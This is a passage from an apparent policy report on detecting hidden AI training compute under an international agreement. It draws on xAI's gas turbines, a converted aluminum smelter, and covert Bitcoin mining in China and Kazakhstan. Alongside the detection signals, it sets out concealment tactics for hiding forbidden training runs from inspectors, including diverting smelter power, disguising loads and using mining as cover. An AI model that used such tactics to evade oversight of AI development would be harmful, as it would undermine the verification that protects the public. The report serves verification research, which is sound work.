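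The legal dispute was over whether the turbines counted as "mobile." Mississippi's environmental regulator treated turbines on trailers as exempt from air permits for up to a year. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable turbines need permits. The civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI in April. The Justice Department sided with xAI in June, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. xAI told the court that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that on 30 October a federal judge let the case continue and ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules.

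Meanwhile the state had approved 41 permanent turbines with about 1.2 GW of capacity, and its permit board upheld the decision after a hearing in November (Ireland 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). In July xAI agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines, but it has until July 2027 to do so (Campbell 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). xAI shut down the first 11 in August.

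The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had connected Colossus 2 to the grid by 1 December 2026, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026). By then, the turbines had powered the site for about thirteen months. Musk said the connection would add almost a gigawatt, which TVA did not confirm. Two more buildings should raise the data center to 1.7 GW.

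### What the case shows about a hidden project

xAI needed a little over four months from the first visible work to about 100,000 H100s, and less than eight months for a much larger cluster at a site with almost no power of its own. These are close to the best times that a hidden project could hope for. xAI could spend billions of dollars, got its chips when it needed them and operated in the open. It also negotiated for months before construction began, and a state's planning would count toward its breakout time.

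If xAI had used the first Colossus for a single forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the run would have ended around 19 April 2025, 360 days after the first visible work. This rough calculation assumes that the run started on 2 September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, continued with 200,000 from 17 February 2025, and had 40 percent utilization throughout. The Center's photographs of all 35 turbines would have come ten days before the run ended. But residents had noticed turbines much earlier, so other parties with good local information would have had more than eight months to respond.

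Outsiders were slower to notice the turbines at Southaven. The first public sign was a series of noise complaints in November 2025, when the first cluster was probably already running. A satellite had photographed the turbines in September, but the image could give no warning until someone looked at it. The state regulator had known since July, but in a country that was cheating, the regulator would keep quiet and noise complaints might never reach a newspaper.

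The response was slower still. Almost a year after the first ones arrived, xAI agreed to remove the Southaven turbines, and it got another year to do so. At its size in June 2026, Colossus 2 could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 26 days. Comparing these times is somewhat unfair to the courts and regulators, who were dealing with air pollution under a federal government that wanted the data center to keep running. But parties to an AI agreement could also face a host government that defends the site.

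A state that wanted to hide such a project could skip the press conference, close its airspace to small planes and keep its permits secret. A fence would help little, since analysts counted the turbines at Southaven from above even though black fabric covers the fence there. The state could build a roof over its turbines, but they would still need large air intakes and exhaust stacks and would still give off heat. It would probably do better to put the turbines inside a working gas power plant, where another row of hot exhausts looks normal, or to take power from the plant itself. Either choice would limit it to a few sites, and it would need time for extra construction that xAI did not have to do.

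Buying the turbines could also reveal the project. Cleanview reports that Solaris, xAI's main rental partner, had committed about 1,140 MW to xAI, two thirds of Solaris's order book, and that SpaceX disclosed in its stock-market filing a turbine purchase of about $2 billion. Buyers of new large turbines now wait years, so a state in a hurry would want to use machines it already owned.

Much of this exposure comes from the size of the sites. The 35 turbines in Memphis and the 69 in Southaven were hard to overlook, but a hidden site with 10 MW of computers would need only about 19 MW of turbines at xAI's ratio of turbine capacity to computer power. That is one or two trailers, which many factories and hospitals could explain as backup power.

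## Hawesville: an aluminum smelter's grid connection reused for computing

xAI had to bring generators to Memphis because the empty appliance factory came with only 8 MW. Aluminum smelters draw hundreds of megawatts day and night, so one that closes leaves behind a grid connection big enough for a large AI data center. A smelter that is still open has the same connection and an innocent reason for using it.

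### Why aluminum takes so much power

A smelter dissolves alumina, a white powder refined from ore, in molten salt and passes a direct current through it. The current frees the metal, and the oxygen burns away the carbon blocks that carry the current into the salt. Each aluminum atom needs three electrons, so a ton of metal always takes the same electric charge, about 2.98 million ampere-hours. Multiplying that charge by the voltage gives the energy. Modern cells run at around 4.2 volts and waste about 6 percent of the current, because some of the new metal turns back into alumina:

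Energy per ton = 2.98 million ampere-hours × 4.2 volts ÷ 0.94 ≈ 13.3 MWh

Fans, pumps and the conversion of grid power to direct current bring the total to about 14 MWh. Efficient plants need 13, and older ones need 15 or more.

A plant that makes 250,000 tons a year at 14 MWh per ton uses 3.5 million MWh a year, an average of about 400 MW.

The industry's figures agree once plant size is taken into account. Matt Meenan of the Aluminum Association, the US trade group, told S&P Global (2026) that a single smelter needs about 11 million MWh a year, roughly what Boston uses. That is three times the figure above, but he probably meant a new plant. Century Aluminum's *Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus* describes a smelter planned for Oklahoma with a capacity of 750,000 tons a year. At that capacity, 11 million MWh works out to 14.7 MWh per ton.

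The load is steady because the current also keeps the salt molten, at about 960 °C. If the power fails for more than a few hours, the salt freezes in the cells, and a restart can take months.

### From smelter to data center

The smelter at Hawesville, Kentucky, opened on the Ohio River in 1969. Its last owner, Century Aluminum, stopped production in 2022, when energy prices rose after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The shutdown eliminated more than 600 jobs. Century first said the shutdown would last nine to twelve months, according to Ritenbaugh's *Alcoa courts data center industry*, but the plant never reopened.

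Century sold the site on 2 February 2026 to TeraWulf, a company that started in Bitcoin mining and now builds data centers. *Heavy industry competes with AI for grid access* (Plautz, 2026) describes TeraWulf as looking for a site that already had electrical infrastructure. Hawesville had about 480 MW of grid capacity, and its substation was still energized more than three years after the smelter last produced metal.

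In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic leased the whole planned data center for 20 years. TeraWulf expects to spend $3.5 to $4 billion on buildings and permanent equipment, and Anthropic about $10 billion on servers. With 482 MW of facility power, the site could run roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about two months.

The latest schedule is in the third-quarter results that TeraWulf (2026) published on 6 November. The first parts of the data center should be ready for service in late 2027, so first power to the computers is due 20 to 22 months after the purchase. The last parts should be ready in the second quarter of 2028. In August, TeraWulf (2026) had expected to finish in early 2028, so the end date has probably slipped by a few months.

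That is slow compared with the four months xAI needed in Memphis, and the difference has little to do with electricity. TeraWulf found its tenant five months after buying the site and was still demolishing the smelter in August. The construction firm Fluor had begun early engineering in March, but TeraWulf did not sign the full contract for three data center buildings until November (TeraWulf, 2026). Early construction works had started by then, according to Trend's *Fluor signs EPC contract with TeraWulf for Kentucky data center campus* (2026).

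### What the smelter left and what is missing

The details are in an energy plan that TeraWulf (2026) filed with Kentucky in August, together with its contract with the two local electricity cooperatives.

| | What the smelter left | What the data center still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grid lines | Five 161-kilovolt circuits able to carry 482 MW | Any upgrades, which TeraWulf must pay for |
| Substation | Energized and on site | Transformers and switches that bring the power down to server voltage |
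| Land | More than 250 buildable acres | Demolition and cleanup |
| Buildings | Smelting halls | Three new data center buildings |
| Water | An old authorization for large withdrawals | A closed-loop cooling system |

TeraWulf needed new permits and a new power contract to reuse the smelter's site. The state approved a water authorization no larger than the smelter's, but the company also had to get permits for stormwater and for building in the floodplain, and it still had to apply for an air permit for its backup generators. TeraWulf and the cooperatives signed the power contract on 20 March, less than seven weeks after the sale, and in mid-August they were still waiting for the state's Public Service Commission to approve it. A government that was cheating could skip most of these steps.

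A state that reused a smelter's grid connection for a data center would still need to install new electrical equipment. A smelter connects its cells in series, so a line of 250 cells at 4.2 volts each needs about 1,050 volts of direct current, at several hundred thousand amperes. Ordinary servers take alternating current at a few hundred volts. The smelter's rectifiers, which convert the grid's alternating current to direct current, and the thick metal bars that carry the current from cell to cell are therefore of little use to a data center. A 100 MW data center needs around 40 transformers of 2.5 MW each, plus switches, cables and batteries. Transformers are scarce, so a state would want to have them in stock.

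Smelting halls also make poor server rooms. They are long sheds with heat vents along the roof, and decades of smelting leave carbon dust and fluoride behind. TeraWulf is putting up new buildings instead. A state in a hurry might clean out one hall and place sealed server containers inside, which would also leave the roof looking the same from above. Or it could build an ordinary-looking warehouse on the smelter's land and run cables from the substation.

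### How much time the old connection saves

TeraWulf's other projects allow a rough comparison, since the same company is developing them in the same market.

| Site | Electrical equipment at the start | Expected first use |
|---|---|---|
| Hawesville, Kentucky | Energized substation, about 480 MW | First computing space in late 2027 |
| Muskie, Kentucky | Substation under construction | First grid power in the fourth quarter of 2028 |
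| Lake Hawkeye, New York | Former industrial site with some equipment | About 2029 |
| Morgantown, Maryland | Working power plant of about 210 MW | 2030 |

Muskie is the most useful of these. TeraWulf bought it in May 2026, and the first electricity should arrive 29 to 31 months later. Hawesville had electricity on the first day. But if Muskie's first building is ready when its power arrives, the time from purchase to running computers will be only about nine months longer there than at Hawesville, where the buildings take longer than the power.

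The smelter's connection thus saves about two and a half years of waiting for power, but only about nine months on the finished data center. The two-and-a-half-year saving applies to a state that already has halls, cooling equipment and chips. The saving is probably bigger compared with a truly bare site, because Muskie already has transmission lines to connect to. LEX 18's *TeraWulf acquires 1 GW Eastern Kentucky HPC campus to expand AI infrastructure* reports that the local utility is connecting its new substation at Muskie to an existing 765-kilovolt network. A state that built its own gas plant would wait even longer. Gallucci (2026), in *Loss of green smelter highlights Kentucky's need for clean electricity*, puts the wait for turbines alone at three to five years.

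Old industrial equipment does not guarantee speed. Lake Hawkeye and Morgantown both still need approvals, and neither is likely to have a data center before 2029.

A state that took over a closed smelter and matched xAI's pace at its two Memphis data centers could probably have computers running in four to eight months, if it had chips, transformers and cooling equipment ready. Because the smelter already has a grid connection, the state would not need turbines, which were the first part of xAI's work that outsiders noticed.

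### Other closed smelters

There are many such sites. In the United States, producers have closed or idled more than 30 smelters in 45 years, and only four were active at the start of 2026. Early that year the aluminum company Alcoa was offering ten closed or idle sites for sale, and Ritenbaugh reports that its chief executive was courting data center developers. The chief executive expected to complete the first sale by the end of June and thought two more could follow quickly. He said Alcoa had always planned to sell the sites, and that AI had changed what they might be worth.

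Massena, in northern New York, went through a similar conversion years earlier. Alcoa shut one of its two smelters there in 2014, and in 2018 the Bitcoin company Coinmint moved into the closed plant with plans for up to 435 MW. Bitcoin machines tolerate heat and dust better than AI servers and need almost no network between them, so Coinmint could use the old buildings. Alcoa kept its other Massena smelter, a few miles away, running.

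Other kinds of factories also leave such connections. AlCircle's *Kentucky's former aluminium smelter and uranium plant find new role* describes plans for a 1.8-gigawatt data center at Paducah, Kentucky, where the US government enriched uranium in a plant that once drew more than 3 gigawatts. The plans include new gas-fired power plants, so the old grid connection, or the power available through it, may not be enough.

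### Smelters that are still running

A working smelter is a harder case for an AI agreement than a closed one. Suppose a plant draws 400 MW for four equal lines of cells, and its owner shuts one line and sends that 100 MW to 100,000 H100-equivalents next door. The site still draws 400 MW, and the state has built no power line or substation and bought no turbines. Neither of the warning signs at Memphis, a sudden new load and a row of trailers, would appear.

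China has by far the most room for this. In 2017 its government set a ceiling on smelting capacity, usually given as 45 million tons a year. At 13.5 MWh per ton, a fair average for China's relatively modern plants, smelting at the ceiling would use about 608 million MWh a year, or 69 gigawatts of continuous power. Actual production in 2024 was about 44 million tons, according to official statistics, which corresponds to 68 gigawatts. Smelting uses about 6 percent of China's electricity.

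No state has the chips to use that much power. Even the pooled American project that Berg and Ho imagined would need only about 18.5 gigawatts at full load, roughly a quarter of what China's smelters draw. Diverting 1.5 percent of Chinese smelting would free about 1 gigawatt, enough to power a million H100-equivalents and complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about a month. A state with many smelters is therefore unlikely to run short of hidden power, and would be limited by its supply of chips and buildings to house them.

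Many Chinese smelters, especially in Shandong and Xinjiang, also have their own coal-fired power plants. Foreign analysts would learn little about what these plants supply by studying the public grid. Chinese companies have also been moving smelting capacity to Yunnan, in the southwest, for its hydropower, which can leave generators and cables unused at the old sites.

### Why the meter reveals so little

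The Hawesville contract shows how little an electricity company needs to know about its customer. The cooperatives read the meter about once a month. The contract lets their staff enter the site to reach the substation and the meters, but not the data center itself. The regional power market's records still list the connection point as "BREC.Century," after the smelter's old owner. Everyone involved knows what TeraWulf is building, so none of this is suspicious. But in a country that was cheating, an outsider with only the monthly readings and the name of the connection point could easily mistake the data center's load for a smelter's.

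Readings taken many times a second would be more useful. A smelter's load is almost flat, apart from brief jumps when a cell malfunctions, while a training run's load can swing by many megawatts within seconds. A smelter's large rectifiers also distort the current differently from the power supplies in servers. Utilities already measure distortion, and the contract requires TeraWulf to pay for correcting any that exceeds an engineering standard. But a state could smooth the swings with batteries, as xAI did in Memphis, and it would be unlikely to share detailed readings unless the agreement required it.

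Comparing electricity use with metal output is a better check than looking at electricity use alone. In the example above, the plant normally makes 250,000 tons. With one line shut, it makes 187,500 tons but still uses 3.5 million MWh, or 18.7 MWh per ton. No modern smelter uses that much electricity per ton, so inspectors with true production figures would see the problem immediately.

The same check fails for a small diversion. If the owner diverts only 10 MW, output falls to about 244,000 tons and the site's electricity use per ton rises from 14 to 14.4 MWh, an increase that aging cells could also explain.

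A careful owner could avoid leaving even this trace by improving the plant's cells so that they need 13.5 MWh per ton instead of 14. The plant would make the same amount of metal from the same deliveries of alumina and free 14 MW, enough power to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about three weeks. If the owner never reported the improvement, the accounts would not change. The same improvement across all of China's smelters would free 2,600 MW. A check on electricity per ton can therefore catch a diversion of 100 MW from a single plant, but to catch 10 MW it would have to be accurate to better than 3 percent while relying on figures supplied by the state.

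### Signs that a smelter has changed use

Deliveries of raw materials are harder to fake than production figures because they happen outdoors. Making a ton of aluminum takes nearly two tons of alumina and over 400 kilograms of carbon. Shutting 100 MW of smelting would cut alumina use by about 330 tons a day, or 13 truckloads of 25 tons. At a plant that normally receives more than 50 truckloads a day, an analyst who counted trucks or rail cars for several weeks would probably notice the drop. To hide it, the state could keep the deliveries coming and store the alumina or send it away at night, but this would cost money and workers might talk.

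In its plan, TeraWulf reassures neighbors that the data center will bring no smoke, odors or round-the-clock trucking. All of these disappear when a smelter becomes a data center, but only if the smelter has closed completely. If three of four lines keep running, there will still be some smoke and trucking, but less than before.

Smelting cells turn roughly half of their electricity into waste heat, and they are so hot that much of it rises out through the roof vents. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, but at a temperature closer to that of a warm bath, and the operator needs machines to remove it. If the servers were in a nearby building, a thermal camera might show one smelting hall going cold while that building grew warm. In Memphis such a camera worked from an aircraft, but a cheating state could keep aircraft away. It could also make the change harder to see by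 putting the servers in the idle hall and blowing the warm air out through the same vents.

New cooling equipment is probably the best visible sign that a smelter site is being used for computing. Outside air cools smelting halls, so a smelter has little use for rows of large fans or cooling towers. A 100 MW data center needs many of them, and they have to be outdoors, on a roof, or at least open to the outside air.

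A state could hide some of this equipment by using river water, but the water use would then be a clue. The Hawesville smelter took 550,000 gallons a day. An evaporatively cooled data center with 401 MW of IT power would use around 4.6 million, assuming the common industry figure of 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour. TeraWulf instead plans to use a closed loop, which reuses the same water and releases its heat to the air.

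Smelters also emit carbon tetrafluoride gas when a cell runs short of alumina, and few other industries release much of it. If a plant's emissions stopped, it would almost certainly have stopped making metal. Measuring a one-quarter drop in emissions at a single smelter from outside the country would be much harder, because emissions vary a lot from month to month.

Smelter workers would notice the conversion before any instrument detected it. The Hawesville smelter employed more than 600 people, and TeraWulf expects to need 95, with perhaps as many again for Anthropic. A government could keep paying the idle workers so that they did not have to look for other jobs, but they would still know that smelting had stopped. The secret would come out quickly in a country with a free press but might last much longer in China.

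Inspectors could recognize several of these signs only by comparing the plant with its earlier state. An agreement could give them a baseline by requiring each party to declare its smelters at the start, including their lines, cooling equipment and usual deliveries. Without that baseline, a smelter that had converted one line a year before the agreement would look normal from the first inspection on.

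### What the lost metal would cost

Shutting down 100 MW of smelting for a year would give up about 63,000 tons of aluminum, worth $188 million at an assumed price of $3,000 a ton. The real loss would be smaller because the smelter would stop buying alumina and carbon. The 100,000 H100s that use the power would cost about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price. Each year of operation would therefore add at most about 6 percent to the cost of the chips in lost aluminum, which would hardly deter a government that wanted a forbidden AI model.

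In an open market, switching a smelter's power to computing is profitable without any secret purpose. According to S&P Global, an Alcoa executive told a conference in December 2025 that smelters look for power at $30 to $40 per MWh, while data centers pay more than $100. The electricity for a ton of aluminum costs $490 at $35 per MWh and $1,400 at $100, which is close to half the assumed price of the metal. TeraWulf's tax estimates imply that it expects to pay about $230 million a year for electricity at Hawesville, or roughly $55 per MWh if the site runs at full power. Few smelters could afford that price, but it adds little to the cost of a data center full of expensive chips.

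These prices also give a cheating state an excuse. Smelters often close for lack of cheap power, so a state could blame the power market for closing a line and then quietly keep using the connection. The excuse works best if the plant admits that it has shut the line, because that explains the lower metal output and the missing alumina trucks. Inspectors could still ask why the plant's electricity use had not fallen too, but a plant with its own generators might never have to answer that question.

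Power shortages can hide even larger diversions. When Yunnan ran low on hydropower in late 2023, the province ordered its smelters to cut output by more than a million tons a year. That much smelting takes about 1,500 MW. Aluminum market analysts followed the cuts closely, but for their effect on the metal supply. In a dry year, a state that wanted 1,000 MW for computing could announce similar cuts and send the power to a data center. Detecting the diversion would require checking whether the state was really short of electricity.

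## Bitcoin mining in China and Kazakhstan: large loads that nobody declared

A state with a smelter can hide computers behind a load that inspectors expect to see. Bitcoin miners have tried the harder task of connecting a large new load to the grid without telling anyone. They did this on a national scale in 2021, when China banned mining and many of the machines moved to Kazakhstan. Kazakh officials soon knew that about 1,000 megawatts of new demand had appeared, but took months longer to find the buildings.

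Bitcoin miners run machines that guess answers to a numerical puzzle. Whoever finds a valid answer adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record and earns new coins. The rate of guessing, called the hashrate, is usually measured in EH/s, or bill billion guesses per second. The machines in use in 2021 needed very roughly 60 joules per trillion guesses on average, so 1 EH/s took about 60 MW. The power estimates below for 2021 and 2022 use that figure, which could easily be off by a quarter.

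### Mines and AI data centers

To a power company, a Bitcoin mine looks much like an AI data center. Thousands of machines, each drawing a kilowatt or more, run day and night at a nearly constant load and turn almost all of their electricity into heat. An owner can move the machines by truck to any building with a big enough grid connection.

Bitcoin mines are easier to build and hide than AI data centers. Mining machines, like those at the closed smelter in Massena, need little cooling and almost no network between them, so an owner can spread them over many buildings. They can also stop whenever power runs short, while engineers have to restart an interrupted AI training run from its last saved state. Frances (2026), in *Bitcoin News Today*, reports estimates from the investment firm CoinShares of $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt for mining infrastructure and $8 million to $15 million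 for AI infrastructure. Mining chips cannot train AI models, so mining is better evidence of how fast a state could find power than of how fast it could build a working AI cluster.

### China before and after the ban

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a University of Cambridge research center, estimated each country's share of mining until January 2022. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) gives the figures up to August 2021, and the center's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) adds the next five months. The last two rows of the table come from Hashrate Index, a data service that uses a different method.

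| Date | China's share of world mining | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Not estimated |
| Just before the June 2021 ban | About 38% | 3,400 MW |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | None reported |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 1,800 MW |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 2,400 MW |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 2,900 MW |
| Spring 2026 | 12% | 2,300 MW |

For 2025 and 2026, the power column uses an assumed 20 joules per trillion guesses, because machines had improved. Covert miners may well use older machines, which would draw more power than the column shows.

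Anyone can calculate the world's total hashrate from how often miners add to the public record, which is how outsiders knew that 38 percent of the world's mining stopped in June 2021. Locating the machines is harder. Most miners join pools, which combine their guesses and share the earnings. Each machine connects to its pool over the internet, so the pool's operator can see its internet address, which usually indicates the country. Four pools gave Cambridge their totals by country, and one stopped doing so in November 2021.

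A miner can defeat this method by routing the connection through a server in another country. This happened in Cambridge's data for August 2021, which placed about 9 percent of world mining, or 11 EH/s, in Germany and Ireland combined, although researchers knew of no significant mines in either country. At 60 MW per EH/s, the machines would have drawn about 660 MW elsewhere.

The Chinese figures for September 2021 have the same problem. They show China going from zero to 30.5 EH/s in a month, which, if accurate, would mean 1,800 MW of new mines. Cambridge's researchers doubted that anyone could find or build so much hidden space so quickly. In their data, the world's hashrate rose by only about 16 EH/s between August and September, so at least 14 EH/s of China's apparent comeback must have come from machines that were already running somewhere. The researchers think many Chinese miners had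 kept operating behind foreign addresses during the summer, then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones, which are faster and so earn slightly more.

The September jump is therefore poor evidence of how fast miners can build, but better evidence of how long outsiders can be wrong about hidden mining. In October 2021 Rauchs reported, correctly, that declared mining in mainland China had effectively dropped to zero. Seven months later, Cambridge published the evidence of a large underground industry.

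The Chinese authorities also used internet addresses to find miners. According to Bloomberg (2021), officials in Jiangsu province traced about 4,500 addresses linked to illegal mining and found that about a fifth belonged to public institutions. This method would be much less useful for finding AI sites. Miners have to stay connected to the Bitcoin network to earn anything, but a state can load its training data onto a site and then disconnect the site from the internet.

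Covert mining has continued in China. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) ranked the country third in the world in the last quarter of 2025, with about 145 EH/s. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026) relays a lower share for spring 2026. These figures combine pool data with sales of mining machines and the software the machines run, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). They therefore depend less on internet addresses, but the company does not know where each machine ended up. The research firm CryptoQuant separately estimated China's share at 15 to 20 percent, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis (2025).

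The South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) attributes the rebound partly to cheap electricity and the many data centers built in some energy-rich provinces. TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) points to Xinjiang and mentions rumors of police raids there. If the estimates are even half right, more than a thousand megawatts of banned mining were still running four years after the ban, despite China's powerful police force and state-owned grid. The authorities may tolerate some of it, but a government that wants to shut down hidden computers can still fail to find or close many of them.

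### Kazakhstan's missing electricity

Kazakhstan attracted the displaced miners because its government kept electricity prices low and the country usually had power to spare. Many Chinese firms were also selling their machines cheaply. Kazakhstan's share of world mining rose from 8.2 percent in April 2021 to 18.1 percent in August, and Cambridge's estimate of mining there peaked in October at 27.3 EH/s, or about 1,600 MW.

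Kazakh officials noticed the rise in electricity demand before they could fully explain it. The Astana Times' *Kazakh Government Calls for Increased Regulation of Crypto Mining Industry* reports that the deputy energy minister, Murat Zhurebekov, said in November that demand had risen by 1,000 to 1,200 MW since January. He blamed miners for most of the increase. According to Fortune (2021), he put it at 8 percent, compared with the usual 1 to 2 percent a year.

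Data from the national grid company, KEGOC, allow a rough check on Zhurebekov's figure. KEGOC's *Operational Report* shows that generation grew by 6,362 million kilowatt-hours, or 5.9 percent, in 2021, an average increase of 726 MW. Normal growth would explain 120 to 250 MW of that, leaving roughly 480 to 600 MW. If the miners' load started near zero and grew evenly through the year, its average would be half its final size, so it would have reached about 960 to 1,200 MW by December. This agrees with his figure, but the calculation assumes that miners caused all of the unusual growth and ignores the cuts that KEGOC imposed on them in the autumn.

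Officials disagreed much more about how the load was divided between registered miners, called "white," and unregistered ones, called "gray." Only about 50 companies had registered.

| Official estimate | Registered miners | Unregistered miners |
|---|---|---|
| Energy ministry, November 2021 | 600 MW | Up to 1,200 MW |
| Energy minister, a later statement | Over 600 MW | 340 MW |
| KEGOC, report on 2021 | Over 1,000 MW | Not counted |

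The first row comes from a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2021) and the second from The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners*. KEGOC does not define its categories, and some of its 1,000 MW may have belonged to miners the ministry called gray. Even with the grid company's cooperation, the government did not know the size of the hidden load to within a factor of three.

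Kazakhstan was short of electricity in 2021. Its imports from Russia rose 44 percent that year, and KEGOC rationed power to miners. Mining contributed to the shortage, but so did emergency shutdowns, which kept turbines out of service for 44,366 hours, 63 percent more than the year before. Miners complained that the government was making them take the blame. In January 2022 a large blackout hit southern Kazakhstan and neighboring countries, and the Kazakh authorities blamed mining for that too.

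### From rationing to raids

Kazakhstan's government could limit miners' electricity long before it could find all the miners. Cryptonewz's *Kazakhstan Won’t Restrict Electricity to Lawful Crypto Miners, Minister Says* (2021) dates the first rationing to September 2021, while KEGOC says it was told to limit supply at a meeting on 1 October. The cuts applied to miners whose supply KEGOC could identify, and averaged about 110 MW in October and 280 MW in November. From 24 to 31 January 2022, KEGOC cancelled all planned deliveries to these miners.

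Gray miners were harder to find. Many were in basements or abandoned factories, and the deputy minister did not explain how officials would locate them. Reuters' sources thought satellites could detect their heat. The government also put pressure on the companies that sold them electricity. A supplier that had served unregistered miners had to hand back its income from those sales, and one that ignored KEGOC's instructions for about a week could have its financial obligations in the power market multiplied by 28. This was sensible because a supplier knows which buildings its power goes to.

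In mid-February 2022, teams from the energy ministry and the police began disconnecting mining sites and cut off 202 MW within a few days. The ministry counted 13 farms, while the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Alikhan Smailov instructs to take decisive action against grey mining* reports 34 illegal sites for the same 202 MW. According to QazaqGreen's *Mining Gambit* (2022), 128 MW of the total was in the southern region of Turkestan. The raids removed between a sixth and three fifths of the gray load, depending on which estimate of that load is right.

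Kazakhstan's government said on 15 March that another 106 mines had shut down, 51 of them by force. CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan Crackdown Forces 106 More Crypto Mines to Close* (2022) reports that the people involved in mining included a brother of the former president and the chairman of a large power company. Such men could probably get a grid connection with few questions, and a junior inspector would have had good reason to leave them alone.

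### Megawatts per month and months to discovery

Zhurebekov's figures imply that miners added 100 to 120 MW a month between January and early November 2021. Cambridge's data imply 150 MW a month, if the world's hashrate in April was about the same as in January. On that assumption, Kazakhstan's hashrate rose from roughly 12 EH/s to 27 EH/s in six months.

These rates are close to xAI's at Southaven, where it installed between 100 and 180 MW of turbines a month. In Kazakhstan, many separate owners reached a similar pace without building power plants, by using the grid's spare capacity. Growth stopped in the autumn, when that capacity ran out. A state that relied on spare capacity would face the same limit, and would reach it sooner if its grid was already short of power.

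Individual sites can also go up quickly. The mining company Bitdeer broke ground on a mine at Gedu, in Bhutan, in March 2023 and had 100 MW running by August, according to FullyCrypto. An AI site of that size would usually take longer, so five months is closer to a lower limit than a typical build time.

After the influx began in May 2021, Kazakhstan's government took four or five months to notice the shortage and start rationing, and about nine months to begin disconnecting gray miners in large numbers. The mines that inspectors found in Turkestan used 128 MW. H100s using that much power could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about seven and a half months, so a state that started the run on the first day of the influx would have finished before the raids began.

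But the mines in Turkestan may have been spread across several farms, and the average farm on the ministry's list drew only about 16 MW. A single site of that size would need about five years for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run and nineteen days for a 10²⁵ run. Miners could spread out with almost no drawback, but a state trying to train a very large model would have to link its sites or use one much bigger site.

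Officials also noticed the load only because it was large for Kazakhstan. The country's average demand usually grows by 120 to 250 MW a year, so a single 100 MW site could have passed as ordinary growth. China's grid would hide far more. Its average load is about 1,150 GW, judging from smelters' share of national electricity use, and 1,200 MW is roughly 0.1% of that.

### When the government is doing the hiding

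The Kazakh miners were private companies hiding from their own government. The grid company, KEGOC, had a strong reason to look for them because it had to prevent blackouts, and inspectors could enter any building. A state that was breaking an AI agreement would control the grid company, the inspectors and the published statistics. It could also run more power plants or cut power to other customers before a shortage appeared. An agreement that monitored electricity use would then depend on figures from organizations that were helping the state cheat.

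From 2017 to 2021, Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, helped a mining company that used a tenth of the city's electricity (Shen, 2023, *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*). Officials presented the mine as a big data and cloud computing business, and Xiao told the company to "put up a performance" when inspectors visited. *Chinese Government Official Sentenced To Life In Prison For Illegal Operations* (VOI) reports that he also ordered departments to falsify statistics and reclassify the mine's electricity use.

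The company ran more than 160,000 machines at one point. They would have drawn about 200 MW, assuming about 1.3 kilowatts each, which is a fair guess for machines of that period. Xiao kept up the disguise for about four years with help from a city government but not the national one, and a court eventually gave him a life sentence. A national project would have more power to keep people quiet, but it would also face foreign intelligence services, which presumably had little interest in a Bitcoin mine in Jiangxi.

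Bhutan is a closer match for a state that hides its own computers, because its sovereign fund, which owns the national power company, built mines without announcing them, starting around 2020. In November 2023 Forbes identified what appeared to be four of these sites. According to Business Insider's *Remote mountain Kingdom of Bhutan is operating secret, state-owned Bitcoin mining facilities* (2023), the reporters used satellite images and sources who knew about the country's investments. The images showed long rectangular buildings and cooling equipment among forests and mountains. Discovery took about three years, but no treaty obliged anyone to look, and journalists found the sites with commercial images once they had a reason to search.

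A treaty violator could also use legal mining as a cover, because a hidden AI data center that draws 100 MW and gives off heat around the clock would look like a licensed mine from outside. Inspectors would have one useful check, which is to compare the site's electricity use with its bitcoin output, much as they could compare a smelter's electricity use with its metal output. At 20 joules per trillion guesses, a 100 MW mine should make about 5 million trillion guesses per second (5 EH/s) and earn roughly half a percent of all new bitcoin. The owner could show the mining pool's records and the coins. A determined state could fake this evidence by paying for mining elsewhere, but it would have to keep paying for as long as the hidden site ran, and the pool would have to hide where the machines were.

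## The waiting list for new turbines and transformers

Kazakhstan's hidden mines stopped multiplying when the grid's spare capacity ran out. A state in the same position would need new generation for its hidden computers. A buyer who orders a large gas turbine now waits three to five years for it, and large transformers take two to three. However, a hidden site can do without most of the machines that have the longest waits, and a government has ways to get them that a private buyer lacks. Other parties therefore may not have years to notice what a cheating state is doing.

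### Why the factories are slow to expand

The hardest part of a gas turbine to make is the hot section, where burning gas pushes against the blades. In the largest turbines this gas is hot enough to melt the blades, so cooler air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating shields the surface. Few foundries can cast such blades, and they also supply jet engine makers. Tom's Hardware's *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion* reports that some blades and combustors have lead times measured in years. An LM2500, a turbine based on a jet engine, has thousands of parts that workers assemble by hand, and final testing often takes weeks.

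The American manufacturer GE Vernova is expanding anyway, mostly inside its existing plants. According to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026), the company had installed about 325 new factory machines by mid-2026. It planned to produce turbines at a rate of 20 GW a year from the third quarter, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. New factory machines typically take six to twelve months to reach their planned output, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026), a computer-written summary of remarks by the chief executive, Scott Strazik.

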